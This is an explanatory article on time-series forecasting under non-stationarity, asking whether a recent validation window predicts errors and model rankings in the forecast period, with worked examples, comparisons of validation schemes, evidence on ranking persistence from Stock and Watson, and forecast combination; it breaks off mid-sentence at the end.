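# Non-stationary time-series forecasting: can a recent validation window stand in for the forecast period?

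## What is a validation window asked to do?

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at successive times, such as monthly unemployment, daily hospital admissions or the speed of traffic on a road every five minutes. Time-series forecasting uses past values, sometimes with other information, to estimate future ones. Forecasters usually have several candidate models and no future data to compare them on, so the standard solution is to hold back the most recent part of the history, called the validation window, forecast it with each model, and see which forecasts are closest. This works only if the period they want to forecast resembles the validation window.

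Many series are generated by a process that changes over time. Statisticians call such series non-stationary. *Modelling our Changing World* (Castle and Hendry, 2019) explains non-stationarity as a change over time in key properties such as the mean and the variance. Even so, anyone who wants to predict "must assume that something does not vary with time", according to the textbook *Introduction to Time Series and Forecasting*. What has to stay constant depends on what the forecaster wants from the held-back data.

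### A ten-year example

Take a manufacturer with ten years of monthly sales figures, 120 in all, who needs a forecast for each of the next twelve months. The usual arrangement looks like this:

| Term | Months | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation window | 1 to 108 | Past data that the manufacturer uses to fit each model's parameters |
| Validation window | 109 to 120 | Past data, kept out of the fitting, on which the manufacturer compares or grades the models |
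| Forecast origin | 120 | Last date with data when the manufacturer makes the forecast |
| Forecast period | 121 to 132 | Future dates for which the manufacturer wants forecasts |

To compare the models, the manufacturer treats month 108 as the forecast origin. It fits each model to the first nine years of data, forecasts the tenth, and scores the forecasts. It then normally refits the best-scoring model on all 120 months, so the model it uses differs slightly from the one it scored.

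Twelve months is a conventional length here. *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016), a summary of the forecasting researcher's advice by the software company SAS, recommends holding out about 20% of a long history, and at least as many periods as the longest forecast requires. For the manufacturer, the first rule gives about 24 months and the second a minimum of 12. The lecture notes *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* divide ten years of weekly insurance claims into nine for training and one for testing. In those notes, a "testing set" is used to choose models and a separate "validation set" is kept for a final check, while many machine-learning researchers swap the two terms.

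The most common score is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes:

MSFE = (1/k) × Σ (outcome − forecast)², summed over the k months in the window.

Errors of 2, −1 and 3 units have squares of 4, 1 and 9, so their mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is about 4.7. Squaring weights large errors heavily, so a single bad month can dominate a twelve-month score. The relative MSFE is a model's MSFE divided by a benchmark's, and it is below 1 when the model beats the benchmark.

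### What it means for the process to stay the same

The strict version of constancy is strong stationarity. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, define a series as strongly stationary if the joint probability distribution of the values inside a short sliding window is the same wherever the window sits. The values may still differ from one year to the next. If the sales series were strongly stationary, months 109 to 120 and months 121 to 132 would be two draws from the same distribution, and a fixed forecasting rule would have the same expected error in both.

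A regime is a span of time over which the process stays roughly the same. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, gives economic examples of regimes changing. The volatility of several macroeconomic series dropped sharply around the mid-1980s, as the "Great Moderation" began, and the relationships among such series changed abruptly in the recession of 2007–09. An abrupt, lasting change in the process is a structural break. If the break moves the average level of the series, forecasters call it a location shift. Drift is a gradual change in the process.

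Some series can be forecast even though their mean changes, because the change follows a constant rule. Suppose sales rise by 2 units a month and peak every December. The mean is different every month, so the series is non-stationary by the strict definition, but the trend and seasonal pattern stay the same. A forecaster can estimate both, project them separately, and model the stationary remainder, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out. *What can be forecast?*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, states the weaker assumption that the environment may change but will keep changing in the same way.

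A change in the rule is much worse. If the monthly trend turns from +2 to −1 just after the forecast origin and the model keeps projecting +2, the forecast error grows by 3 units each month and reaches 36 units by the twelfth. If random scatter alone gave an MSFE of 2 in the validation window, the MSFE over the 12-month forecast period would be about 490. The rising trend added no error in the validation window because the model included it.

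### Assessment and selection

A validation window is used for assessment and selection, which rely on different assumptions about the forecast period. Assessment means estimating how large a given model's errors will be, which the manufacturer needs to know to decide how much spare stock to hold. Selection only requires predicting which of the candidate models will do better.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, state the two problems formally. Write L_t(f) for the expected loss of model f at date t, where the loss might be the squared error and the expectation runs over the distribution of the data at that date. Assessment means estimating L_t(f) for one model. Selection means picking, from a list of models, one whose L_t(f) is close to the smallest on the list. For two models the quantity of interest is the performance gap:

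Δ_t = L_t(A) − L_t(B).

It is negative when model A is better and positive when model B is. Let the subscripts V and F stand for averages over the validation window and the forecast period. The assumption behind a validation window then comes in two strengths:

- For assessment, L_V(A) must be close to L_F(A).
- For selection, Δ_V and Δ_F must have the same sign.

If every model has the same loss in the forecast period as in the validation window, the ranking also stays the same. The assessment condition, when met exactly for all candidates, therefore implies the selection condition, but the reverse does not hold. Rossi makes the same distinction between "absolute" forecasting ability, where a model is judged in isolation, and "relative" ability, where it is judged against competitors.

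A small calculation shows how much a model's error in the validation window can differ from its error in the forecast period. Suppose the manufacturer has removed trend and season, leaving a constant level plus independent random scatter with a variance of 2. Model A forecasts the long-run average. Its only error is the scatter, so its expected MSFE is 2. Model B forecasts the average of the last two months. The scatter in that average adds a variance of 1, so Model B's expected MSFE is 3, and Model A is the better choice in the validation window. The table gives each model's expected MSFE in the window and under three possible futures. Where the forecaster updates monthly, it leaves out the first two months of adjustment.

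| Situation | Model A | Model B | Gap (A − B) | Was A the right choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation window | 2 | 3 | −1 | |
| Scatter triples; monthly updating | 6 | 9 | −3 | Yes |
| Level shifts by 2 units; monthly updating | 6 | 3 | +3 | No |
| Level shifts by 2 units just after the origin; whole year forecast at once | 6 | 7 | −1 | Yes |

When the scatter triples, both models' scores triple, so the relative MSFE of A against B stays at 0.67. The validation score therefore still works for selection, but not for assessment. A manufacturer who set the spare stock by it would be using the better model but would hold far too little stock.

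The models' ranking reverses when the level shifts and the forecaster updates every month. Model B adjusts to the new level within two months, and its MSFE returns to 3. Model A keeps forecasting the old average, so each of its errors now includes the 2-unit shift, which adds 4 to its MSFE. Model B's validation score accurately predicted its later errors, but choosing the model with the lower validation score would have meant choosing the worse one.

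The last row has the same shift, but the forecaster issues all twelve forecasts from month 120, so neither model can react. Both scores rise by 4, and the gap between them stays the same. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of cancellation to argue for comparing models in pairs. Two models evaluated on the same data share many of the same shocks, and the shared part may cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Selection is often the easier task for that reason.

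The table also illustrates Rossi's warning that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. In the row where the scatter triples, both models do worse even though the level they estimate stays constant. In the last row, the level breaks but the relative performance of the two models does not change.

Some wrong selections do more harm than others. Han and colleagues prove that the loss from picking the window's winner is never more than the error in the estimated gap between the models. If the winner really is the better model, the loss is zero. If it is not, the loss equals the size of the true gap. The estimated and true gaps then lie on opposite sides of zero, so the estimate is off by at least that amount. Two nearly equal models may therefore swap places often without doing the forecaster much harm.

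Using the same window to choose a model and estimate its loss also tends to make the estimate too low. If ten models are equally good, their validation scores will still differ by chance, and the lowest score, which the forecaster picks, will usually be below the loss all ten share. *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* therefore advises grading the chosen model on separate data that played no part in the selection. With only ten years of monthly data, setting some aside for this leaves less for training or selection.

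### Three ways the window can mislead

The forecaster never sees Δ_V, only an estimate of it from a limited number of months. Call that estimate D, and write Δ_O for the performance gap at the forecast origin. The error in using D as a guide to the forecast period then splits exactly into three parts:

D − Δ_F = (D − Δ_V) + (Δ_V − Δ_O) + (Δ_O − Δ_F).

The same split works for a single model's loss, with L in place of Δ.

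**Too few observations (D − Δ_V).** Twelve months is a small sample, even in a stable regime. In the example above, with normally distributed scatter and monthly updating, the monthly difference between the two models' squared errors has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. Averaging over twelve months leaves a typical chance error of about 0.8, so the worse model wins roughly one time in ten. If the manufacturer issues all twelve forecasts from a single origin, the worse model wins more than one time in five, because model B's twelve errors then all depend on the same two months of data. This is one reason for rolling-origin evaluation, which repeats the test from many successive origins. Halving the chance error takes about four times as many months.

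**Data from an outdated regime (Δ_V − Δ_O).** A longer window provides a larger sample, but it may include data from conditions that no longer hold. Suppose the manufacturer scores the models over 48 months. For the first 36, the level kept shifting and model B led by 3. For the last 12, the level has been steady and model A has led by 1. Model B leads by 2 on average over the whole window, so the manufacturer picks it, even though model A does better in the current regime.

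**A change after the forecast origin (Δ_O − Δ_F).** Even if the window is long enough and fully up to date, the process may still change in month 121. No split of the past data can reveal a break that left no trace in them. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that even a rolling-origin evaluation would then grossly underestimate the forecast errors.

Capponi and colleagues give a bound for the same problem. With high probability, the error in a gap estimated over a given look-back (how far into the past the comparison reaches) is at most the sum of a "cost of limited data" and a "cost of stale data". The first term is mainly the standard deviation of the loss differences divided by the square root of the number of observations, times a constant that depends on the confidence required. The second is the largest difference between the gap at any date in the look-back and the gap at the date to be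 forecast. Because they measure staleness against the target date, the second term includes both an outdated regime and a change after the origin. A forecaster choosing a window can trade a larger sample against older data, but no choice of look-back protects against a change that has yet to happen.

### Why recent data are the default

Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, holds that forecasters should ideally evaluate their methods in the situations where they will use them. Data from the forecast period are not yet available, and the months just before it are the nearest substitute in time. If the process drifts slowly, so that the performance gap changes by at most some small amount c each month, the gap k months before the target date can differ from the gap at that date by at most k × c. This limit is tightest for the latest months. If the process moves in jumps, the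 latest months are the least likely to predate the last jump.

Holding out the end of the series also reproduces the real task of forecasting later dates from only earlier data. A final block of twelve months contains every calendar month once, which matters for seasonal sales.

The most recent months may be the best for judging a model, but by the same reasoning they are among the best for fitting it, and validating on them means leaving them out of the fitting data during validation. Closeness in time is also only a proxy for similarity. If a strike shut the manufacturer's main customer for most of the tenth year, the ninth year may look more like the eleventh than the tenth does.

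## When does the end of a series make good validation data?

How well the most recent months represent the forecast period depends on how and when the process changes. It may drift slowly, or it may have a break before the validation window, inside it or after the forecast origin. A small artificial series can show what happens in each case.

In a simpler version of the earlier comparison, the series is a constant plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Model A still forecasts the long-run mean, but model B now forecasts the last observed value. Both models forecast one period ahead and update every period. Model A's only error is the new noise, so its expected MSFE is about 1. Model B's error is the new noise minus the previous period's noise, so its expected MSFE is 2, the sum of the two variances. Validation in a calm period therefore favours model A.

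If the level then jumps by 2 units, both models' errors in the first period include the whole jump, so model A's MSFE is about 5 and model B's is about 6. One period later, the last observed value is at the new level, so model B's MSFE returns to 2. Model A's stays near 5 because one new observation hardly changes a long average. If that average includes 100 periods from before the jump, model A's MSFE is still about 4.3 after ten periods at the new level, and it takes about 100 periods to fall to model B's.

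### Four timings of a change

The table shows this example for a validation window of 12 periods followed by a forecast period of 12. Model A's mean stays at the old level throughout, and the drift moves the series' level by 0.1 per period.

| What happens | Window: A | Window: B | Forecast period: A | Forecast period: B | Does the window's winner stay ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift starts 12 periods before the window | 4.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 2.0 | Yes |
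| Drift starts as the window opens | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | No |
| Break well before the window | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Break in the window's 4th period | 4.0 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Break in the window's 11th period | 1.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | No |
| Break just after the forecast origin | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 | No |

Hewamalage and colleagues recommend taking validation data from the end of the series when the process changes gradually, because the latest points may already reflect the change. In the first row they do, and the forecaster correctly picks model B. In the second row the drift is just as slow but has only begun, so model A still has the lower score. The ranking flips once the level has moved about 1 unit from the old mean, which happens near the end of the window. Late data are the best available guide to a drift, but they always lag behind it, and the lag matters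 most when the ranking of two models is about to change.

If a series breaks before the validation window opens, so that the whole window lies in the new regime, validation scores usually carry over to the forecast period. The exception is a model that is still adjusting to the break. Suppose a third model forecasts the average of the last 24 periods, and the level jumps by 2 units just as the window opens. During the window, that average still mixes old and new data, and the model's MSFE is about 3.5, against 2.3 for model B. In the forecast period, the old data drop out of the average, and the model's MSFE is 1.4, against 2.0 for model B. The ranking reverses because the model's fit changes, even though the process is the same in both periods. A separate literature covers how much history to keep after a break.

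If a break falls inside the window, the window's score is an average over two regimes. Wherever the break falls, model B has one bad period, and its error totals 28 over the twelve periods. Model A's total depends on how many periods it spends at the wrong level. If the break comes in the last three periods, model A has the lower total, and the forecaster picks the model that has just stopped working. A period-by-period list of errors would give the forecaster a hint of the problem, but two or three large errors in a row can also be bad luck.

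When the break comes after the forecast origin, model A is truly better in the validation window, but its error over the forecast period is more than twice model B's. As Hewamalage and colleagues note, no validation scheme can reveal such a break in advance. A forecaster's suspicion that such breaks are common has to come from outside the window.

### Location shifts and their remedies

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry, in *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999), and related work, argue that location shifts are a main cause of forecast failure, meaning forecasts that suddenly become much worse than their past record. A simple model shows why other breaks tend to do less damage. Suppose the series returns part of the way to its mean μ each period:

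y_t = μ + ρ(y_{t−1} − μ) + noise.

If ρ, the strength of the link to the previous period, changes to ρ*, the one-step forecast misses by (ρ* − ρ)(y_{t−1} − μ), plus noise. The series spends time on both sides of its mean, so these misses average out to about zero. If the mean moves from μ to μ*, the forecast misses by (1 − ρ)(μ* − μ), plus noise. Apart from the noise, that miss has the same sign every period. With ρ at 0.5 and a shift of 2 units, forecasts are off by 1 unit on average, because they still revert towards the old mean. The misses continue until the forecaster re-estimates the mean on enough new data.

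Clements and Hendry discuss two remedies. Differencing means modeling the change from one period to the next instead of the level, so the old mean drops out. Intercept correction keeps the original model but adds its latest error to the next forecast. In the constant-plus-noise example, both remedies turn model A into model B. Differencing a constant leaves an expected change of zero, so the forecast is the last value. Adding model A's last error to the mean also gives the last value.

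In calm times, the correction therefore raises the MSFE from model A's 1 to model B's 2, because it carries forward the noise in the last observation along with any news about the level. Adding only half of the last error raises the MSFE in calm times to just 1.25. From the second period after the shift, the MSFE is then 2.25, almost as good as model B's 2.

Whether model B is the better choice depends on how often shifts happen. Over 12 calm forecast periods, its total squared error is 12 higher than model A's. If a 2-unit shift comes in the first period, its total is 32 lower. Model B therefore has the lower expected total if the chance of such a shift is above about 27%. A forecaster can learn almost nothing about that chance from a calm validation window.

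Neither remedy helps with a multi-step forecast made before the shift. If the forecaster issues all twelve forecasts from one origin and the level then jumps, the last observed error predates the jump, so adding it to the forecasts only adds noise. Model B then scores 6 in every period against model A's 5. If the forecaster instead always predicts h periods ahead, model B misses the new level for h periods after the shift. In the example, its total score over the 12 periods is below model A's only if h is less than 9.

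Two evaluations of the same months can therefore favor different models. If the jump comes in the first month of a validation year, model A is more accurate when both models forecast the whole year from one origin, and model B is more accurate when the origin moves forward each month. Each result is correct for forecasters who work that way, so an evaluation should update the models as often as the forecaster will in practice.

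### Ways to split the past

The final block of a series is one source of validation data. The main alternatives differ in how much data they test on and whether they allow training on data from after the test period.

| Scheme | Training data in each run | Test data in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Last block | Everything before the final block | The final block, once |
| Rolling origin, growing window | All data up to the origin | The block after the origin |
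| Rolling origin, fixed window | The latest stretch of fixed length up to the origin | The block after the origin |
| Repeated holdout | A stretch before a randomly chosen origin | A shorter stretch after it |
| Blocked cross-validation | All other blocks, earlier and later | Each block in turn |
| Random cross-validation | All other observations | A random share of the observations, each share in turn |

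With a single series, the last block tests only one forecast for each number of steps ahead, and the result may reflect something peculiar to that period, such as a Christmas season. A rolling origin repeats the test over several periods. A growing training window keeps all the old data, which suits short series. A fixed-length window drops the oldest data as it moves forward, which may help when they come from an outdated regime.

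Cross-validation is the standard method for data without a time order. It uses every observation for both training and testing, but most of its runs train on data that come later than the test data. Hewamalage and colleagues accept cross-validation for stationary series and purely autoregressive models, which predict each value from a fixed number of previous ones, provided the model's errors show no remaining correlation over time. If correlation remains, cross-validation underestimates the errors. Removing a predictable trend and seasonal pattern first can make some non-stationary series suitable too. For other non-stationary series, Hewamalage and colleagues prefer a rolling origin, unless the series is too short for it.

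### Which schemes predict later errors best?

In *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, Schnaubelt (2019) simulated autoregressive series whose parameters changed over time in known ways. Each series in the main comparison had 10,000 observations. Schnaubelt fitted a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) or a small neural network to the first 80% and measured its actual error on the last 20%. He then used eight validation schemes to estimate that error from the first 80% alone, and repeated this 1,000 times for each kind of change.

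The table gives 100 times the mean squared difference between the linear regression's estimated and actual errors. Error is the share of the variance that the model leaves unexplained. "To the end" is a variant of the growing window that tests each model on all the remaining data, so the latest data appear in more of the tests.

| What changes in the series | Last 10% | Growing window, next block | Growing window, to the end | Blocked cross-validation | Random cross-validation |
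|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.087 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| The mean jumps | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.53 | 1.13 | 2.60 |
| The coefficients shrink steadily | 0.119 | 0.094 | 0.085 | 0.167 | 0.190 |
| The coefficients jump | 0.73 | 1.26 | 0.89 | 1.62 | 1.79 |
| The coefficients rise and fall in a cycle | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Validating on the last 10% of the data gave the worst estimates when the process stayed the same and the best when its mean or coefficients jumped. When the coefficients jumped, its estimates were typically off by about 9 percentage points of the variance, compared with 13 for random cross-validation. Cross-validation did well when the process stayed the same and when the coefficients followed a cycle, because a cycle brings old conditions back. Across all the changing processes, the growing window tested to the end of the series had the best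 average rank for linear regression, and random cross-validation had the worst.

Schnaubelt derives an approximation that accounts for much of this pattern. For a model that predicts each value from the one before, let φ_t be the strength of that link in the training data, φ_v its strength in the test data, and n the number of training observations. Leaving out a term for how the link curves within the training data, the share of variance that the model explains is roughly

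φ_v² − (φ_v − φ_t)² − (1 − φ_t²)/n.

The first term is the best achievable score. The second is the loss from training under different conditions, which more data from the same old period would not reduce. The third is the loss from having too little data. If the link weakens from 0.5 to 0.45, the second term is 0.0025, and the third is the same size when n is 300. Below 300 observations, the shortage of data adds more loss than the outdated conditions do, and above 300 it adds less.

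Schnaubelt's further simulations fit this account. In one set, the coefficients of a 10,000-observation series shrank steadily by up to 30%. When the decline was below about 6%, all the schemes did about equally well except validating on the last block. Time-ordered schemes with several origins were best for declines between 6% and 18%, and validating on the last block was best above 18%. In another set, Schnaubelt fixed the decline at 10% and varied the length of the series. Cross-validation, particularly in blocks, did best on series shorter than about 2,000 observations, while validating on the last block did best on very long ones.

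These results probably make validation look more reliable than it generally is. The simulated parameters kept changing in the test period as they had before, often by small steps, so the experiment did not include a calm history followed by a large, unprecedented break. The share-price test in the same paper does use real data. Schnaubelt drew 1,000 samples of about five years of daily data on 250 companies from the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and trained models to predict whether a share would beat the day's median return. For the random forest, the error rate estimated by random cross-validation was off by about 1.04 percentage points, and the estimate from the growing window tested to the end was off by about 0.53. Models for this task are typically right only about 54% of the time, so half a percentage point is a noticeable part of their advantage over guessing.

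Evidence from a wider range of real series supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) used 62 half-hourly, hourly and daily series, including water use, solar radiation and electricity demand. The study estimated a model's error from the first 70% of each series and checked the estimate against the last 30%. On the 31 series that a statistical test classed as non-stationary, repeated holdout and the last block had the best average ranks, and random cross-validation was among the worst, while on the 31 stationary series random cross-validation ranked first. The main model was a set of regression rules that predicted one step ahead, and a random forest and a linear method led to similar conclusions.

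That last result did not hold in a larger sample. Hewamalage and colleagues report that in a later version with 174 series, blocked cross-validation was best for the stationary series. Time-ordered testing was still better for the others. The differences can also be small compared with the variation between series. Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues tested 53 real series in a forerunner to this work, *A Comparative Study of Performance Estimation Methods for Time Series Forecasting*. The time-ordered schemes ranked better, but their advantage was not statistically significant.

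Hewamalage and colleagues object to the choice of models in this research. The rule-based model and the random forest had no specific way to handle trends or shifts, and such models are poor at predicting values outside the range they were trained on. A validation scheme may therefore rank well because it accurately estimates the large errors of an unsuitable model. The schemes may rank differently if the forecaster removes the trend first.

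### Picking a model

All these experiments concern assessment, but Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) tested selection directly in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*. They used 3,111 series, mostly daily ones from the M4 forecasting competition, each with at least 500 observations. For every series, they used each of ten validation schemes to choose among 50 model configurations on the first 70% of the data, then checked the choices on the remaining 30%.

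The schemes found the best model only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for random choice. But their mistakes usually added little error. The median loss, counting correct choices as zero, was between 0.28% and 0.35% of the best model's error for nine of the schemes and 0.58% for the last block. Many of the 50 candidates were variants of the same few methods, all working from the same past values, so a scheme could often miss the best model and still choose one nearly as good. The small losses fit Han and colleagues' bound.

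The poor result for the last block matters for the usual practice of validating on recent data. The block held 30% of the data available for selection, or at least 105 observations, but it was a single stretch, and its peculiarities affected the choice. Series length mattered too. On the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations, the median loss was 2.25% for the last block and between 1.28% and 1.70% for the others. Most business and economic series are shorter still, and selection with 120 monthly observations will probably be harder than in any of these tests.

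Random cross-validation had a median loss of only 0.32%, close to the best schemes, even though an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers had found it the worst at estimating the size of errors. A scheme that underestimates every model's error by a similar amount can still rank the models correctly. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that breaking the time order is generally not a problem when selecting a model. Their evidence is weaker for series with breaks, because they did not report results separately for stationary and non-stationary series. They also found large losses on some series under every scheme, which the median does not show.

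### A limit on every scheme

A forecaster would like three things from a validation scheme: training sets nearly as large as the full history, tests that cover most of that history, and training data that always come before the test data. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that no scheme can provide all three. Let α be the share of the data in the smallest training set, β the share that the tests cover between them, and Λ the largest share that any run takes for training from after its earliest test point. Then

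α + β ≤ 1 + Λ.

The proof for strict time order, where Λ is zero, is short. If the earliest month in any test is month 61 of the manufacturer's 120 months of sales, the tests can cover at most months 61 to 120, which is half the data. The run that tests month 61 can train only on months 1 to 60, the other half. Moving the earliest test month later increases the training share and reduces the test share by the same amount, and moving it earlier does the reverse.

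The usual 12-month validation window gives α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. The models train on nearly as much data as the final forecast will use, but the score does not measure how they would have done in the other nine years. If the last year was calm, for example, the score does not reflect how well they would have forecast a downturn in year four. Testing on more years means training some models on much shorter histories. Li notes that this usually overstates the error of the final model, and it favours simple models, which need less data to perform well.

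Five-fold blocked cross-validation has α = 0.8 and β = 1, so Λ must be at least 0.8. It gets its large training sets and full coverage by training on later data. The harm depends mainly on how close the later data are to the test points. Li illustrates this with 3,000 periods of pure noise, standing in for daily share returns, and a model that tries to predict the sum of the next 20 returns. Real skill is impossible, but the targets of neighbouring periods share 19 of their 20 returns. Random five-fold cross-validation gave a correlation of 0.32 between forecasts and outcomes, because nearly every test point had a close neighbour in the training data. Blocked five-fold cross-validation used the same amount of later data and gave 0.004.

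Leaving a gap around the test data removes most of this false skill but shrinks the training set. When Li excluded all training points within 2 periods of each test point, the correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.13, and a 10-period gap reduced it to 0.01.

A gap between the training and test data does not solve the problem of a changing process. If the level of the series shifted in year six, a model trained on years seven to ten and tested on year six has already learned the new level. When the next shift comes, the manufacturer's model will not have been trained on later data, and only a time-ordered test reproduces that situation.

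## Does the model that did best recently go on doing best?

A validation scheme can measure past accuracy well and still lead to the wrong choice, because the models' ranking may change afterwards. In *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, Stock and Watson (2003) found that, for economic forecasts, beating a simple benchmark in one period was almost no guide to beating it in the next.

### Two periods in seven countries

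Stock and Watson used quarterly data for 1959–99 from the G7 countries, with up to 43 series per country. Most were asset prices, broadly defined, including interest rates, share prices, exchange rates and the price of gold. Investors set these prices with the future in mind, so economists expect them to help predict inflation and growth.

Stock and Watson tested models that each forecast inflation or output growth from that variable's past values and those of one other series. They moved the forecast origin forward one quarter at a time, with a growing training window, and forecast four quarters ahead. They calculated each model's MSFE relative to that of an autoregression without the other series, separately for 1971–84 and 1985–99.

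The table covers the models based on asset prices. There are 211 combinations of predictor, country and measure for inflation, and another 211 for output.

| Result against the autoregression | Inflation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Better in both periods | 6% | 10% |
| Better in 1971–84 only | 18% | 21% |
| Better in 1985–99 only | 29% | 16% |
| Worse in both periods | 46% | 53% |
| Expected to be better in both if the periods were unrelated | 9% | 8% |

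The last row is the product of the success rates in the two periods. For inflation, 25% of the models beat the benchmark in the first period and 36% in the second, which gives 9%. The actual share that beat it in both periods was slightly lower. About a quarter of the inflation models that succeeded in 1971–84 succeeded again in the second period, compared with nearly 40% of those that had failed. For output, models that succeeded in the first period were somewhat more likely to succeed in the second, at about 32% compared with 23% of those that had failed.

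These counts don't measure the size of each win or loss, so Stock and Watson also correlated the logarithms of the relative MSFEs across the two periods. The correlation was −0.22 for inflation and −0.21 for output. When they included predictors that were not asset prices, such as unemployment and the money supply, it was −0.08.

A correlation can be turned into the chance that a winner stays ahead. Suppose a forecaster draws two models at random from the pool and keeps the one that did better in the first period. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and have a correlation of r between periods, the chance that it also does better in the second is

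1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If the correlation is 0.5, the model that did better recently has a two-in-three chance of doing better again, and if it is zero, the chance is even. At −0.22 the chance is about 43%, so the forecaster would have done slightly better by choosing the model that did worse. The 43% is a rough figure because the real scores include some extreme values.

The most striking case is the US term spread, the interest rate on long-term government debt minus a short-term rate. When the central bank tightens monetary policy, short-term rates rise relative to long-term ones, and an economic slowdown often follows. The model using the spread to forecast US output growth had a relative MSFE of 0.48 in 1971–84, less than half the benchmark's error, but 2.51 in 1985–99.

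The spread model stayed about as accurate as before, while the autoregression improved. The autoregression's typical error (the square root of its MSFE) fell from 3.19 percentage points in the first period to 1.31 in the second, as the US economy became steadier. Multiplying these errors by the relative scores gives the spread model a typical error of about 2.2 points in the first period and 2.1 in the second. A forecaster in 1984 could have estimated the size of the spread model's future errors quite well from its past ones, but would still have chosen the wrong model.

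### Chance or change?

Even if the economy had not changed, some models would have done well in one period and badly in the other by luck. Stock and Watson give several reasons why luck is not the whole explanation. One is that most of the improvements on the benchmark in forecasting inflation, and many of those in forecasting output, were too large to be likely if the predictors had been useless. Another is that 78% of the inflation models based on asset prices and 71% of the output models showed instability when tested for changes in their coefficients.

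They also simulated what luck alone would produce. For each of 788 combinations with complete data, they estimated one set of relationships from the whole history. They then generated 5,000 artificial histories in which those relationships never changed, and forecast the same two periods. The table shows how much the relative MSFE changed from the first period to the second.

| Spread of the changes in relative MSFE | Real data | Simulations with stable relationships |
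|---|---|---|
| Middle 50% of cases | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Middle 80% of cases | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The changes were three to four times as widely spread in the real data as in the simulations. But the simulated shocks had constant variance, so part of the difference may come from the fall in economic volatility in the mid-1980s rather than from changes in how the predictors worked.

Stock and Watson list many possible causes for the changes, including new monetary policies, financial development and different kinds of economic shock. For example, a central bank that stabilizes inflation can make a formerly good predictor of inflation useless. But such failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to foresee.

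Testing for a statistically significant relationship in the full history also did not help identify models that kept beating the benchmark. For 40% of all the inflation models, a standard test showed that the predictor added information beyond that in past inflation. When forecasting two quarters ahead, only 9% of the models beat the benchmark in both periods, and those that passed the test were no more likely to do so than those that failed.

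These results apply less directly to a validation window of a few months. Each of Stock and Watson's periods lasted about 15 years, and the economy can change a lot between the middle of one and the middle of the next. Two consecutive 12-month windows are much closer together, but chance affects each score more.

The formula above can combine the two effects. Suppose the true performance gaps between models have a correlation of 0.9 from one year to the next, but chance accounts for half the variance of the gaps measured over 12 months. The correlation between this year's measured gap and next year's true gap is then 0.9 × √0.5, or about 0.64, and the winner stays ahead about 72% of the time. A 15-year window would remove most of the chance error, but if the true gaps in the two periods were unrelated, the winner would still have an even chance of falling behind.

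### Where rankings do persist

Aiolfi and Timmermann (2006) found past performance more informative. In *Persistence in forecasting performance and conditional combination strategies*, they applied a range of linear and nonlinear models to economic series from the same seven countries. They found strong evidence that models near the top or bottom of the ranking tended to stay there.

It is easier to explain why the worst models tend to stay worst. Suppose nine models are equally good and a tenth has twice their MSFE. The tenth will usually come last in any reasonably long window, but luck decides which of the nine comes first. A past ranking can therefore help a forecaster discard bad models even when it is almost useless for choosing among the good ones.

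*Relative performance persistence of financial forecasting models and its economic implications* (Poddig, Baitinger and Fieberg) applies Aiolfi and Timmermann's method to a wide range of models that forecast financial returns. Relative performance persisted in most of the ranking but not at the top, and the worst models often became the best in the following period. On average, an investor would have done best with models from the middle of the past ranking.

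Models designed for changing conditions do not reliably remain the best. *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* tested several ways of modeling structural breaks on many economic series. Breaks mattered for forecasting in the vast majority of cases, but no single model was consistently the best.

Results are more favorable on data from the M4 forecasting competition. In the selection test by Cerqueira and colleagues, validation identified the best model several times as often as random choice would have. Most of the series were long, so the test measured past performance more precisely than most economic studies do. The later data directly followed the validation data, which gave past performance less time to become outdated.

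### Combining forecasts instead of choosing

Forecasters usually respond to unstable rankings by combining the forecasts, most simply by averaging them. They may average across different models or across versions of one model fitted on different estimation windows. Stock and Watson averaged their models' forecasts after dropping the highest and lowest. For consumer-price inflation, the average based on all the predictors beat the autoregression in 41 of 42 combinations of country, period and forecast length, and matched it in the other.

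For US output growth four quarters ahead, the average of the forecasts based on asset prices had a relative MSFE of 0.76 in 1971–84 and 1.01 in 1985–99, compared with 0.48 and 2.51 for the term spread alone. Averaging lost some of the spread's early advantage but avoided nearly all of its later failure.

Stock and Watson suggest that averaging worked because the models failed at different times and in different ways, so when one went wrong, the others diluted its error. They also tried adding the same predictor to every model, such as the term spread in the output models. Combining those models gave smaller and less reliable gains, probably because the shared predictor made them fail together.

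Timmermann notes in *Forecast Combinations* that simple combinations, such as equal weights, often beat methods that try to estimate the best weights, even though the simple ones ignore correlations between the models' errors. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle because, in theory, they should give more weight to the more accurate models and allow for those correlations.

Two models are enough to show how it can arise. Suppose model C has an MSFE of 1, model D has an MSFE of 1.5, and their errors are independent and average zero. If model C gets weight w, the combined forecast has an MSFE of

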